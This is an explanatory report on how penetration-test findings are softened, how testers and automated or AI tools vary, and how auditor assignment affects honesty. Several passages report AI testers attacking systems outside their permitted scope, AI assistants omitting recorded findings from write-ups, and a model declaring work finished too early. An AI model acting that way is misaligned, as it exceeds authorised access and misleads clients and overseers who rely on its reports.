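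*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for software that runs tests automatically, and human testers could follow it too. The rule separates what the evidence proves from the possible consequences described in the finding. Suppose a tester has shown that a login page allows unlimited password guesses but has not broken into an account. The finding stays in the report with a lower grade. A harmless fact becomes an informational note, and a claim without evidence is removed. If a client disproves the worst consequence of a flaw, the tester therefore lowers the grade but keeps the finding in the report.

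A finding can also disappear at the retest without being fixed. In an online discussion started by a user called cron, an anonymous commenter wrote that businesses sometimes respond to serious card-payment findings by switching the system off for the retest. One anonymous comment is weak evidence that this happens, but the tactic would work unless the tester recorded that the system was off.

### Merging findings or moving them to an appendix

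Testers have to decide where one finding ends and the next begins, which Eargle admits is subjective. Three cloud storage folders with the same careless permissions might count as one finding, while two different ways around a login should probably be two. Merging often improves a report. The security company LevelBlue complains of automated tools that produce a thousand-page list of a hundred servers, each missing the same thirty updates. If the updates are missing because nobody is responsible for them, one finding about that is more useful than three thousand entries.

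Merging findings softens a report when it hides the worst flaw or the size of the problem. For example, a tester might combine a critical flaw with four minor ones under the heading "access control weaknesses" and grade the group medium. A client that repaired only the four minor flaws could then say that it had mostly dealt with the finding.

Splitting linked flaws into separate findings can also soften a report. Testers told Knowles and colleagues that CVSS does not account for chains, in which an attacker combines several medium flaws to do serious damage. In an invented example, a website reveals employees' usernames, allows unlimited password guesses and lets any employee download the customer database. If the report lists these as three medium findings, a reader may not realise that together they expose every customer's details. An accurate report would also describe and grade the chain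 as a whole.

Moving a finding to an appendix preserves its wording but changes who is likely to read it. In the meeting Eargle describes, the participants skipped the introduction and methods at the client's request. The client's engineers had already copied the findings into their own task list, and Eargle suspected that some of them would never receive the full document. An appendix suits long lists of test data, but not a flaw that would change a customer's mind about buying, particularly if the customer receives only the executive summary.

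### Rewording a finding

Rewording can soften a finding without making it false. Suppose a draft says that anyone on the internet can read every customer's payment records, and the final version says that access controls in the payments system depart from best practice. The final version is still true, but it leaves out who can attack and what they would get.

Segrue (2020), in *An Update On Non-Aggressive Reporting*, says the tester can adjust the tone of the executive summary to suit the client, but the findings should be short factual statements, and the client must still fully understand the risks. Volkis sets a more demanding standard for the summary, which is that the reader should come away feeling the same way about the system's security as the tester does. By that standard, a summary is too mild if it leaves the reader more confident than the tester, even if no single sentence is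 wrong.

Praise is harder to judge. Galanska, Kruzikova and colleagues (2025), in *From Reports to Actions*, studied how customers understand and use test reports, and recommended that testers include positive findings. Volkis includes them too, because clients need to know which practices to keep. But a summary that begins with two paragraphs of praise may lead a busy manager to underestimate the critical flaw described in the third.

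Wording can also affect the severity score. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), which examines bug bounty reports, submitted by independent researchers who hope a company will reward them for finding flaws, warns that a negotiated score can reflect how the researcher told the story. One flaw scored 8.1 on the bounty platform Huntr and 3.5 in the US government's vulnerability database. Bounty hunters usually earn more for serious flaws, so they have reason to make a flaw sound alarming. A penetration tester's client has reason to prefer a blander description, because it strengthens the case for a lower score.

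### Marking a finding as accepted risk

A client that decides not to fix a finding can mark it as an accepted risk. The testing firm Oneleet leaves this decision entirely to the client, although it advises against accepting anything rated medium or higher. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests through an online platform, also lets clients either fix a finding or accept the risk.

Include Security points out that accepting a risk does not make the finding wrong, and it prints the client's reasons in the report it issues after repairs. Oneleet also includes the client's reason in its report. A bank reading such a report can decide whether it agrees with the client's reasoning. This matters most when the flaw exposes customers' data, because the client is accepting a risk on the customers' behalf.

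Marking a risk as accepted softens a report when the label changes the finding's severity rating or hides the finding. A high-risk flaw is still high-risk after a manager signs a form accepting it. The phrase "no open high-risk findings" in an attestation letter could be accurate only because the firm doesn't count accepted risks as open, so a careful reader should ask how the firm counts them.

### Lowering a severity rating: a worked example

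Changing a grade takes less effort than any rewriting, and CVSS makes it possible to see exactly how it works. A CVSS 3.1 base score adds a number for impact to a number for exploitability, which means how easy the attack is, and rounds the total up to one decimal place. For a flaw that gives an attacker full control of one system, the impact number is 5.873. The other number comes from four judgements:

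exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each judgement has a fixed weight. An attack over the internet has a weight of 0.85, and so does an attack that needs no help from a user. Complexity has a weight of 0.77 if it is low and 0.44 if it is high. The weight for privileges is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account, 0.62 for an ordinary account and 0.27 for an administrator's. The same flaw can therefore get very different scores:

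| What the tester assumes | Exploitability | Total with impact | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No login, low complexity | 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Ordinary login, low complexity | 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 | High |
| Administrator login, low complexity | 1.235 | 7.108 | 7.2 | High |
| Administrator login, high complexity | 0.706 | 6.579 | 6.6 | Medium |

Suppose a tester takes over a company's order-handling server by sending it one carefully written request, and scores the flaw at 9.8 in the draft. The client objects that users have to log in before they can reach that part of the system. The client may well be right, because clients often give testers an account, and a tester who stayed logged in might not have noticed that the attack depended on it. The tester can find out in minutes by logging out and sending the request again. If it fails, the correct score is 8.8. If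 it still works, it is irrelevant that users normally log in, and lowering the score would be softening. The report should also mention if anyone can open an account with an email address, since that makes the login a weak barrier.

Next, the client says that only administrators can use the vulnerable function. The tester can check this too, by repeating the attack from an ordinary account. If the attack fails, the client has corrected a real mistake. But if the tester used an ordinary account for the original attack, the existing evidence already contradicts the client.

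High complexity means that the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The change is fair if the client knows of such a condition that the tester overlooked. For example, the attack may have needed a secret key that the client supplied for the test and that a real attacker would first have to obtain. The change isn't fair if the attack works every time and the client argues only that a skilled tester took three days to find it, because the next attacker may be just as skilled or may copy the method.

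Clients also mention firewalls and monitoring, which can reduce the real risk. LevelBlue gives the reasonable example of a flaw that a scanning tool rates as high even though the machine is on a secure internal network. CVSS accounts for such circumstances in a separate environmental score and leaves the base score unchanged.

A client that wants this flaw off the list of high findings needs only one change if the tester agrees to record that an attacker must physically reach the machine, which lowers the score to 6.8. Requiring an administrator login lowers it to 7.2 and high complexity lowers it to 8.1, so neither is enough alone. A participant in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) admitted choosing the physical access answer arbitrarily to force a low score, with no client involved. Each CVSS score comes with a short code that lists the judgements behind it, so anyone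 who has the codes from the draft and the final report can see which answer changed and ask why.

A ban on exploitation creates a different problem, because the client can get a milder grade by stopping the tester early. If the tester may only show that an attacker could read data, and the report ignores that the attacker might also change data or shut the system down, the 9.8 flaw scores 7.5. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* deals with this by basing the grade on the damage the test has demonstrated and recording the possible damage separately. A reader needs both figures, especially when the client limited the test.

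When testers review grades against the evidence, some should go up. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) compared two versions of an automated testing system, one with an added step for weighing evidence. That version lowered three findings from critical to high, because no data had been extracted, and raised four from low to high, because they exposed passwords or other sensitive information. Each version ran only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. In an ordinary review of a draft, nearly all the changes probably go down, but that doesn't prove the report was softened. Every downgrade could be a fair correction, while grades that should have gone up went unchanged because nobody asked about them.

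### Which findings clients dispute

According to Sullivan, clients most often question the minor findings in reports on web applications. These include detailed error messages, old code libraries, unlimited login attempts, outdated encryption and missing security headers, which are instructions for the browser to block certain attacks. Clients say that they are not a bank, or that the flaw is only on a test system. Sullivan replies that attackers can also reach a test system if it is on the internet, and describes a colleague who found an encryption key in an error message. The colleague used the key to decode the application's responses and found flaws that exposed sensitive information. A client that had insisted on ignoring error messages would have missed these flaws, although most error messages presumably don't lead to such discoveries.

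But clients are often right that a report contains padding. Automated tools may flag a missing header on a public image file, for instance, and removing that finding doesn't soften the report. AppSec Labs' *What 890 security engagements actually find* covers 6,643 findings from one firm's work, most of it penetration testing. Low and informational findings made up 58% of the total, and high and critical ones 16%. The firm remarks that most findings are not critical and that "anyone who tells you otherwise is selling". It found nothing in 234 of the 890 projects, so at least one firm is willing to deliver a report with no findings.

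AI tools may make padding worse. For *AI pentesting in 2026*, the company Pentest-Tools.com surveyed 158 security practitioners who use AI in their work, and only about a fifth had a procedure for sorting large volumes of AI-generated findings. Padding also makes softening easier. A client that has fairly objected to thirty trivial findings can more easily object to a serious one, and a serious flaw downgraded to medium is harder to notice in a list of forty.

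Some clients want a harsher report. TrustedSec's *Non-Aggressive Reporting* (2015) describes a customer who complained that the firm had not been aggressive enough, because the customer needed the report to force change inside its own organisation. Segrue accepts that a tester can be blunter for such a client. *Ethical Dilemmas and Dimensions in Penetration Testing*, by Faily, McAlaney and Iacob, includes interviews with eight testers, one of whom encouraged the client's staff to tell him about problems so that the final report could recommend solutions. An outsider's report may succeed where a security manager's own budget requests keep failing. Requests like these can improve a report, but they are still a form of client influence, and a tester who exaggerates to please a security manager is not independent either.

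Complaints about thin reports are also common. Cobalt surveyed 150 senior security leaders for a study it released in January 2026, and only 36% were fully satisfied with their testing firm. In Cobalt's *The path of modern pentesting*, 20% complained of shallow findings that left out the tester's steps or the details needed to fix the problem. Cobalt sells an alternative to traditional testing, so it has a commercial interest in showing dissatisfaction. Security leaders are also the people most likely to want a thorough report. A sales director with a contract waiting might have answered differently, and the tester may hear from both about the same draft.

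### How often softening happens

None of this testimony gives a rate. The HackerNoon article does not specify how many requests for removal "often" means or how many succeeded. Suppose a firm carries out 500 tests a year and receives two such requests a month. Its managers might well call that often, but it would affect fewer than 5% of the tests. If the firm refused nine requests out of ten, about one report in 200 would lose a finding in this way.

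The testers whom Faily and colleagues interviewed said they rarely faced moral dilemmas. That is reassuring only if they would have recognised softening a report as a dilemma. One insisted that testers must tell clients about vulnerabilities immediately, or nobody would trust the industry. The same tester took a happy client as a sign that the work was broadly right. Someone who holds both views would probably never hide a critical flaw, but might agree to a medium rating without seeing it as an ethical question.

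The choice of interviewees also affects the testimony. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed twelve testers, mostly about their methods, and noted that testers are reluctant to talk to outsiders. They found their first interviewees through security companies, hacking contests and conferences, and asked each to suggest others. This is a practical way to reach a closed community, but testers whom colleagues recommend are likely to be well respected, and those who regularly soften reports have little reason to volunteer.

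Public statements by testing firms have a similar bias. A firm gains by announcing that it refuses improper requests and would lose customers by admitting that it grants them. Sullivan's account is more informative than most because it describes changes that the firm makes willingly and considers normal. Clients have mostly talked about what other clients do.

Counting how often severity ratings are lowered would require records of individual findings. SecureLayer7's *Decoding Pentest Findings* summarises a webinar in which one speaker recommended attaching notes to every contested finding, so that later teams can trace what the tester reported, what the client disputed and how they settled it. AppSec Labs already keeps a record of the severity its testers assigned when they wrote each finding. If a firm published records like these, along with the final severity and the reason for each change,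 outsiders could count the reductions and see how many were based on new evidence.

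## Studies that gave several testers the same system or the same flaw

People outside an engagement seldom know what the tester should have found. Some researchers have addressed this by giving several testers the same system, sometimes with flaws the researchers had planted. Others have asked many people to grade the same flaw. Reports on the same system differ enormously, but the reasons are much harder to identify.

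### Certificates for vulnerable websites

A security seal is a badge on a website telling visitors that a security company has scanned the site and found no problems. The site's owner pays for the scan, so a seal is a cheap, automated counterpart to the attestation letter. For *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues built an online shop with twelve kinds of flaw and had eight seal providers scan it. The best provider found five of the eleven flaws it claimed to look for. Two found none, having only listed open network connections and checked for certain files, which reveals little about a web application. Half of the providers missed a textbook SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the shop's database.

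Three commercially available scanning tools found five or six of the eleven flaws, so most seal providers could have found more flaws by using them. A provider that found nothing had no grounds to refuse the shop a seal. The researchers also evaded all the providers' scanners by adding two lines to the server's settings that redirected the scanners to a harmless page.

Real websites with seals were vulnerable too. Van Goethem and colleagues asked 1,000 of them for permission to attack by hand, and nine agreed. The researchers found severe flaws in seven, spending at most eight hours on each site. Nine volunteers are too few to give a reliable rate. Seals were also not entirely automatic, since they disappeared or reappeared on 333 of the 8,302 sites the researchers watched over two months.

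Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, also recorded what each scanning service required before passing a site. Online merchants that take cards have to pass a scan every quarter. The researchers built a shop with 35 flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect, and obtained scans from six services, four of them approved by the card industry's council. They then repaired only what each service insisted on and ordered new scans until the shop passed.

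| Service | Price per year | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed | Of those left, flaws the service had detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 (approved) | $2,190 | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 1 (approved) | $2,995 | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 4 (approved) | $495 | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 (approved) | $250 | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanner 6 (not approved) | $236 | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 (not approved) | $804 | 7 | 25 | 4 |

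Scanners 1 and 4 have identical results because one company uses the other's scanning system, so the extra $2,500 bought no extra detection. Buyers would struggle to find this out. The researchers withheld the companies' names because some vendors' terms forbid customers from publishing test results.

All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None detected that it sent login details without encryption, and none found the planted SQL injections. The server logged tens of thousands of requests from each scanner, many of them tests for flaws such as SQL injection, so the scanners missed flaws of a kind they were testing for.

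The last column of the table is more interesting because it covers flaws that the services did detect, so poor detection can't explain the results. The industry's rules made repair optional for a few of these flaws, but not for others. All six services noticed that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which the rules treat as an automatic failure. Only two made the researchers fix it, while the other four graded it low or informational and passed the shop.

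These four may have thought the open database unimportant, or they may have wanted customers to pass. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a less strict scanner might earn more, but they did not test this. The scans were automated, so any leniency must have come from the product's settings, where it would have benefited every customer, and not from an employee favouring this shop.

Scanner 2, which detected the most flaws, also reported an SQL injection that did not exist, and the researchers had to change the shop's code to pass. Van Goethem and colleagues suggest that paying customers won't tolerate false alarms that cost them their seal, so providers may adjust their scanners to avoid them and miss more real flaws. If so, commercial pressure makes reports milder by reducing what the scanners detect, even when providers hide no findings.

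### How much skilled people differ

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They asked each tester to work for at least ten hours. Each tester had between 3 and 13 valid findings, and together the ten found 49 different flaws. Only two of these flaws were found by most of the testers, and most of the others were found by just one or two.

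These testers had little reason to be lenient, because their fee was fixed and the researchers wanted findings. Yet someone who read only the shortest list might have thought the network much safer than someone who read the longest would. All ten people found at least one critical flaw, so none would have given the university a clean report.

Skill explains part of the difference. Screen recordings showed that the weaker performers relied on automated tools without checking the results. Time spent actively working did not predict success, although ten hours is short compared with most commercial tests, which last one or two weeks. Chance and attention also mattered. One of the strongest participants noticed a directory server, wrote that it was worth investigating later and never went back, while others reported the server as a flaw. In a commercial test, a lead that appears in the notes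 but not in the report could look like a finding the tester had suppressed.

A larger experiment from November 2026 gave each tester a separate, identical copy of a network. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people, matched them in pairs by experience and gave them eight hours. One person in each pair worked without AI, while the other could use Claude Code, a program that carries out computer tasks on instruction, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

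Among the 20 people without AI, the median was two valid findings and the average was 5.6, because a few people found far more than the rest. Seventeen of them found nothing beyond the internet-facing part of the network. With AI, the median was 14 findings, and 13 of the 20 people reached the internal network. But the highest score, which counted both the number and severity of findings, went to someone without AI.

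The participants and one AI agent working alone established 128 different findings between them. A client whose tester matched the median participant working without AI would have learned of two. The participants earned only about $150 each, so they may have been less experienced or less motivated than consultants who charge £1,200 a day. Even so, a short report is weak evidence that the tester softened it.

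### Grading the same flaw

Testers who find the same flaw may still grade it differently. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four real flaws each from written descriptions. One was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker plant code in a web page that then runs in visitors' browsers. Under the official guidance, this attack needs a user's help because someone has to open the page, but only 58% of participants gave that answer. Needing a user's help lowers the rating of a flaw that would otherwise score 9.8 from critical to high.

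Participants also split roughly 60 to 40 on whether the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. One said that asking ten people about this would get "10 coin tosses". Participants who had used CVSS for longer were not more accurate, so a client can't avoid the problem by hiring a more experienced tester.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one of their severity ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 67 stayed the same, 24 went down and 27 went up. No client was involved, and the ratings did not become more lenient overall.

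This inconsistency could make a report milder even if the tester is honest. Suppose a client asks a tester to reconsider 30 findings but offers no new evidence. If the tester wavers as much as the people in the survey, about six ratings will go down and seven will go up. If the client objects only to the increases and the tester drops them, the report becomes milder even though the tester believes every new rating. The survey probably overstates the effect, because a tester with the original evidence would waver less and the researchers chose flaws known to cause arguments.

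Better evidence and clearer definitions seem to help people agree on grades. Two experts in the Yu experiment separately graded the 128 findings and agreed on 115 of them, or 90%. They had a one-sentence definition of each grade and proof of what the tester had achieved, whereas the people in the CVSS survey had only a description. If a client and tester agreed on such definitions before the test, honest disagreements would be less likely, and a deliberately softened grade would be harder to pass off as one.

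Lin and colleagues list the severity grade each tester proposed alongside the study's final grade. Two testers found what appears to be the same stored cross-site scripting flaw, which one graded high and the other medium. Another tester reported a directory that exposed 27,000 users and could be read without a password. The tester graded it informational, but the final grade was critical. Across the ten professionals, the final grade was higher than the tester's at least 17 times, lower at least seven times and the same about 40 times.

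By the study's standard, these testers graded too low more often than too high, even though they had no client to please. An auditor who saw the same pattern in a commercial firm's reports might wrongly blame the firm's dependence on fees.

### Skill, time, disagreement and leniency

A tester may miss a serious flaw for lack of skill or time, or grade it too low because they sincerely think it is minor. Leniency can also lead a tester to leave a flaw out or grade it too low. Findings can also be lost through poor record-keeping. In the Yu experiment, AI assistants writing up long tests left out results they had recorded earlier, until the participants asked them to check.

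None of these studies can measure leniency, because none compared testers who had different commercial relationships with the client:

| Study | Who did the work | How results varied | Who paid, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Goethem and colleagues | 8 seal providers | 0% to 45% of flaws found | Researchers, as an ordinary customer |
| Rahaman and colleagues | 6 card-industry scanners | 7 to 21 of 29 flaws found | Researchers, as an ordinary customer |
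| *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* | 196 raters, 59 of them twice | 51 of 118 repeat ratings changed | Nobody |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 professionals | 3 to 13 valid findings | Researchers, fixed fee |
| Yu and colleagues | 20 testers without AI, 20 with it | Median of 2 findings without AI, 14 with it | Researchers, fixed fee |

The card-industry scanners all served a customer who wanted to pass. If they were all lenient for that reason, comparing them with each other would not reveal it. The university's testers all worked for a fixed fee, so nobody knows what they would have written for a client who might hire them again. Comparing the scanners with the university's testers doesn't show the effect of commercial incentives either, because the two groups did different work on different systems.

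To isolate leniency, a researcher would have to change only the commercial relationship. For example, all the testers could get the same system, hours and fee, but a random half would believe that the client will decide whether to rehire them, and the rest that an outsider will. Skill, speed and opinions about severity should then differ between the groups only by chance, so any difference in their reports too large to be chance would come from the relationship. Testers in one group might also work less hard, so the researcher would need screen recordings to tell whether they found fewer flaws or reported fewer of those they found.

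Because testers differ so much, chance is a big obstacle. The ten university testers averaged 6.9 valid findings, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 3.6. Suppose that client pressure removes one finding from the average report. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of testers needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3.6² ÷ 1² ≈ 200

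At $2,000 each, 400 testers would cost about $800,000.

An experiment that tested only how people grade a flaw's severity would be much cheaper. Everyone would read the same evidence about one flaw, so differences in time and in skill at finding flaws would not affect the results. If half of the raters grade the flaw as high without client pressure and 30% do so with it, about 90 raters in each group would be enough to detect the difference. That is fewer people in total than the CVSS survey recruited, although a survey can't easily recreate the prospect of losing a real client.

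### Whether AI makes second opinions practical

Few clients pay another £12,000 for a second ten-day test, but AI could make second opinions much cheaper. Lin and colleagues also ran their own AI testing system, ARTEMIS, on the university's networks. One version cost $18 an hour. Another cost $59 an hour and ranked second overall against the ten professionals, and nine of its eleven findings were valid. In the Yu experiment, using the AI model cost about 5% of a participant's pay, or roughly $8. The AI agent working alone made 22 valid findings, although it never reached the internal network. ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025 and earlier, so a newer version would probably do better.

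AI and people also miss different things, which makes a second opinion more useful. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take remote control of a Windows machine through a web page, but ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces and so missed it. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers could not load its page.

Checking the results costs more than running the AI. In Yu and colleagues' study, participants with AI help submitted about 20 findings each. Experts rejected a quarter of those findings, compared with about a fifth of the findings submitted without AI. If each finding takes an hour to check, 20 take two and a half days, which costs about £3,000 at a typical British day rate.

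One AI run is also an unreliable check. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four older models 100 times each against one server with three vulnerable services. The models broke into all three in between 25 and 85 of their 100 runs. The weakest model often declared the job finished too early. Repetition helps, because one model succeeded in 56% of its runs, and at that rate three runs in a row would each miss at least one service only about 9% of the time. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), whose authors mostly work for a security company, likewise recommends judging AI testers on repeated runs and their combined results.

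However, repeated runs of one model may miss the same weaknesses. In the Yu experiment, 12 of the 13 AI-assisted participants who reached the internal network got in through the same application. Two people without AI got in through a network gateway, which no AI-assisted participant managed to do. When the first tester relied on AI, a second opinion would therefore be more independent if it came from a different model or a person.

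AI testers may also attack systems they have no permission to test. Fifteen of the 20 AI-assisted participants did this at least once, compared with two of the 20 without AI, and the agent working alone did it 73 times. No AI system did this in the university study, but a researcher watched each one constantly, ready to stop it. On a live network, an AI tester giving a second opinion would need similar supervision or technical barriers, either of which would add to the cost.

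The low price could even make reports less reliable if the client controls the second opinion. Five 16-hour runs of the cheaper version of ARTEMIS would cost about $1,500, so a client could afford to shop for a mild report. If each run has a 30% chance of grading a high-risk flaw as medium, a client that buys five and shows only the mildest has an 83% chance of getting the lower grade. For a second opinion to reassure a customer or regulator, the client has to agree beforehand to show them every result.

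Even then, a flaw that appears only in the second report would rarely prove that the first tester hid it. Suppose 80% of testers would find a certain flaw and 5% of those would leave it out of their reports. The flaw would then be missing from 24% of reports, and in five out of six of these the tester would have missed it. Repeated second opinions are more useful for finding additional flaws than for catching dishonest testers.

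Checking a severity rating is easier, because nobody has to attack the system again. The client could send the evidence for each finding to a second assessor who doesn't know the original rating. People in the CVSS survey typically took about five minutes per score, so 20 findings would take less than two hours. The second assessment would reveal many lowered ratings, but not findings that the tester left out of the draft.

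## Experiments that changed who chose and paid the inspector

Nobody seems to have given penetration testers the same work and varied only who hired them, but researchers have come closer in other trades. The largest experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported far more honestly once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. The same reform also introduced checks on the auditors' work and, later, bonuses for accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditors.

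### How factories in Gujarat hired their auditors

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Any factory likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year. Most of these factories came under a scheme in which they hired and paid a private auditor themselves. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to find out how accurate the reports were and to try a different system.

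The court had tried to keep Gujarat's auditors honest through several rules. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

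The prices also suggested that many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories in the usual system that reported a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average, and a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

To find the true figures, Duflo and colleagues sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gas, but the college staff found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported that 73% of factories were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the college staff found only 19% in that range.

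The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the repeat measurements did not. Clustering alone doesn't prove fraud, because factories might clean up exactly as much as the law requires, or the regulator might have set the limit to suit them. In either case, though, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too. The repeat measurements also included more very low readings than the auditors' reports did. Some auditors had apparently made clean factories look dirtier than they were, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

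Across all pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings were within the limits, compared with about 56% of the repeat readings. So about 29 in every 100 of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory obeying the law.

### The four parts of the reform

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, in Gujarat. For two years, 233 of them, chosen at random, had audits under new rules, and the other 240 kept the usual system.

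Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered. The factory could not swap this auditor for a cheaper or more lenient one, so a reputation for leniency no longer brought in work.

The auditor's fee came from a common pool the researchers had raised. The fee was 45,000 rupees whatever the report contained, enough to pay for a proper audit of an average factory and leave a small profit.

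The engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the original visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which factories the colleges would choose. The colleges could not serve as auditors for these factories, so they had no reason to please the factories.

In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings with the repeat measurements and paid the more accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

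False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. Auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the particulate limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limits under the new rules than under the old ones, so the reform did more than replace lenient firms with strict ones. The difference also suggests that inspectors were softening reports for money rather than because they sincerely held lenient views.

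About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at every factory they could reach. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new audits, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters and most of them were still over the limit.

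### Why assignment cannot take all the credit

Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part of the reform separately, and they argue that some parts would not have worked alone. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money. Checks have little effect if factories choose their auditors, because a lenient auditor will win more business. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and without checks a factory can still bribe its assigned auditor.

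When bonuses for accuracy began at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. Random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements were already in place, so the bonuses probably had an effect of their own. But the researchers did not choose at random who received bonuses, and something else may have changed that season.

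The evidence that the checks helped is weaker. Late in the experiment, the colleges repeated some measurements at factories in the usual system, which the auditors there had not expected. Auditors whose work had recently been checked this way then reported more accurately at other factories in that system, even though those factories still chose and paid them. A penetration-testing rule that only assigned testers would therefore leave out at least two things that probably helped in Gujarat.

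In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that include random assignment of auditors. The rules leave audit fees to government guidelines and still list audits assigned by a project's owner among auditors' duties. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could damage the auditors' credibility. Until the government settles these details, it is unclear how much of the Gujarat system India has adopted.

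### Random auditors for Italian town halls

An Italian reform comes closer to testing the effect of assignment alone. Professional auditors review the accounts of every Italian municipality, and until 2011 the mayor in effect chose them. A new law replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw but did not change the rules on auditors' pay. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ran out. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could therefore use data on about 5,600 municipalities to compare those that had switched with those that had not yet done so.

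After the switch, municipalities' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. The municipalities collected over 20% more property tax, apparently by pursuing owners whom mayors had previously left alone, and did not cut spending. The improvement began as soon as the new auditor arrived and lasted throughout the term.

The draw also ended almost all reappointments. Mayors had given 57% of auditors a second term before the reform, and only 1% served again afterwards. The hope of renewal seems to have mattered, because the improvement was larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term, and so was still eligible for a second, than where the auditor had been in a second and final term. Personal ties may have mattered too, since the gains came from places where the new auditor lived at least an hour away.

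Better finances are only indirect evidence of more honest reports. Italian auditors advise municipalities as well as checking them, so an auditor with no ties to the mayor might have given better advice without writing a harsher report. Still, the study makes it more likely that taking the choice of auditor away from the client has some effect, even without bonuses or a higher fee.

### Laboratory markets with different employers

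In a laboratory experiment reported in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) transferred the power to hire and fire auditors from managers to investors. Auditors then violated their independence significantly less often. In penetration testing, the equivalent would be to let a client's customer or insurer, who relies on the result, choose the tester.

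Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire (2019), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, had an independent third party choose the auditors and told the auditors that they were working on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose significantly, even though the third party hired at random and so did not reward good work. It rose further when the third party took auditors' accuracy into account. Because the first change both gave auditors a new employer and told them whom they served, it is uncertain which mattered more. The statement would be easy to copy in penetration testing, because a contract could name the customers who will rely on the report and say that the tester owes them an accurate one.

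Formally changing who hires the inspector may also achieve less in practice than in a laboratory. Since 2002, American law has required a committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, to hire the auditor. But according to *Auditor Hiring Control*, managers seem to have stayed involved. A company that moved the choice of penetration tester from its security team to its board could have the same problem, since the board would probably ask the security team whom to hire.

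### Bias in people who mean to be honest

Psychologists have found that people can favour their clients without deciding to, whereas economic models usually treat softening a report as a deliberate decision. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 professional auditors five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

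An effect of eight percentage points is notable because the company was imaginary and could not rehire anyone. The auditors also had reason to be careful, since they had all recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and the title of the consent form they signed included the words "Auditor independence and bias". On a second measure, the value they put on items in the accounts, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

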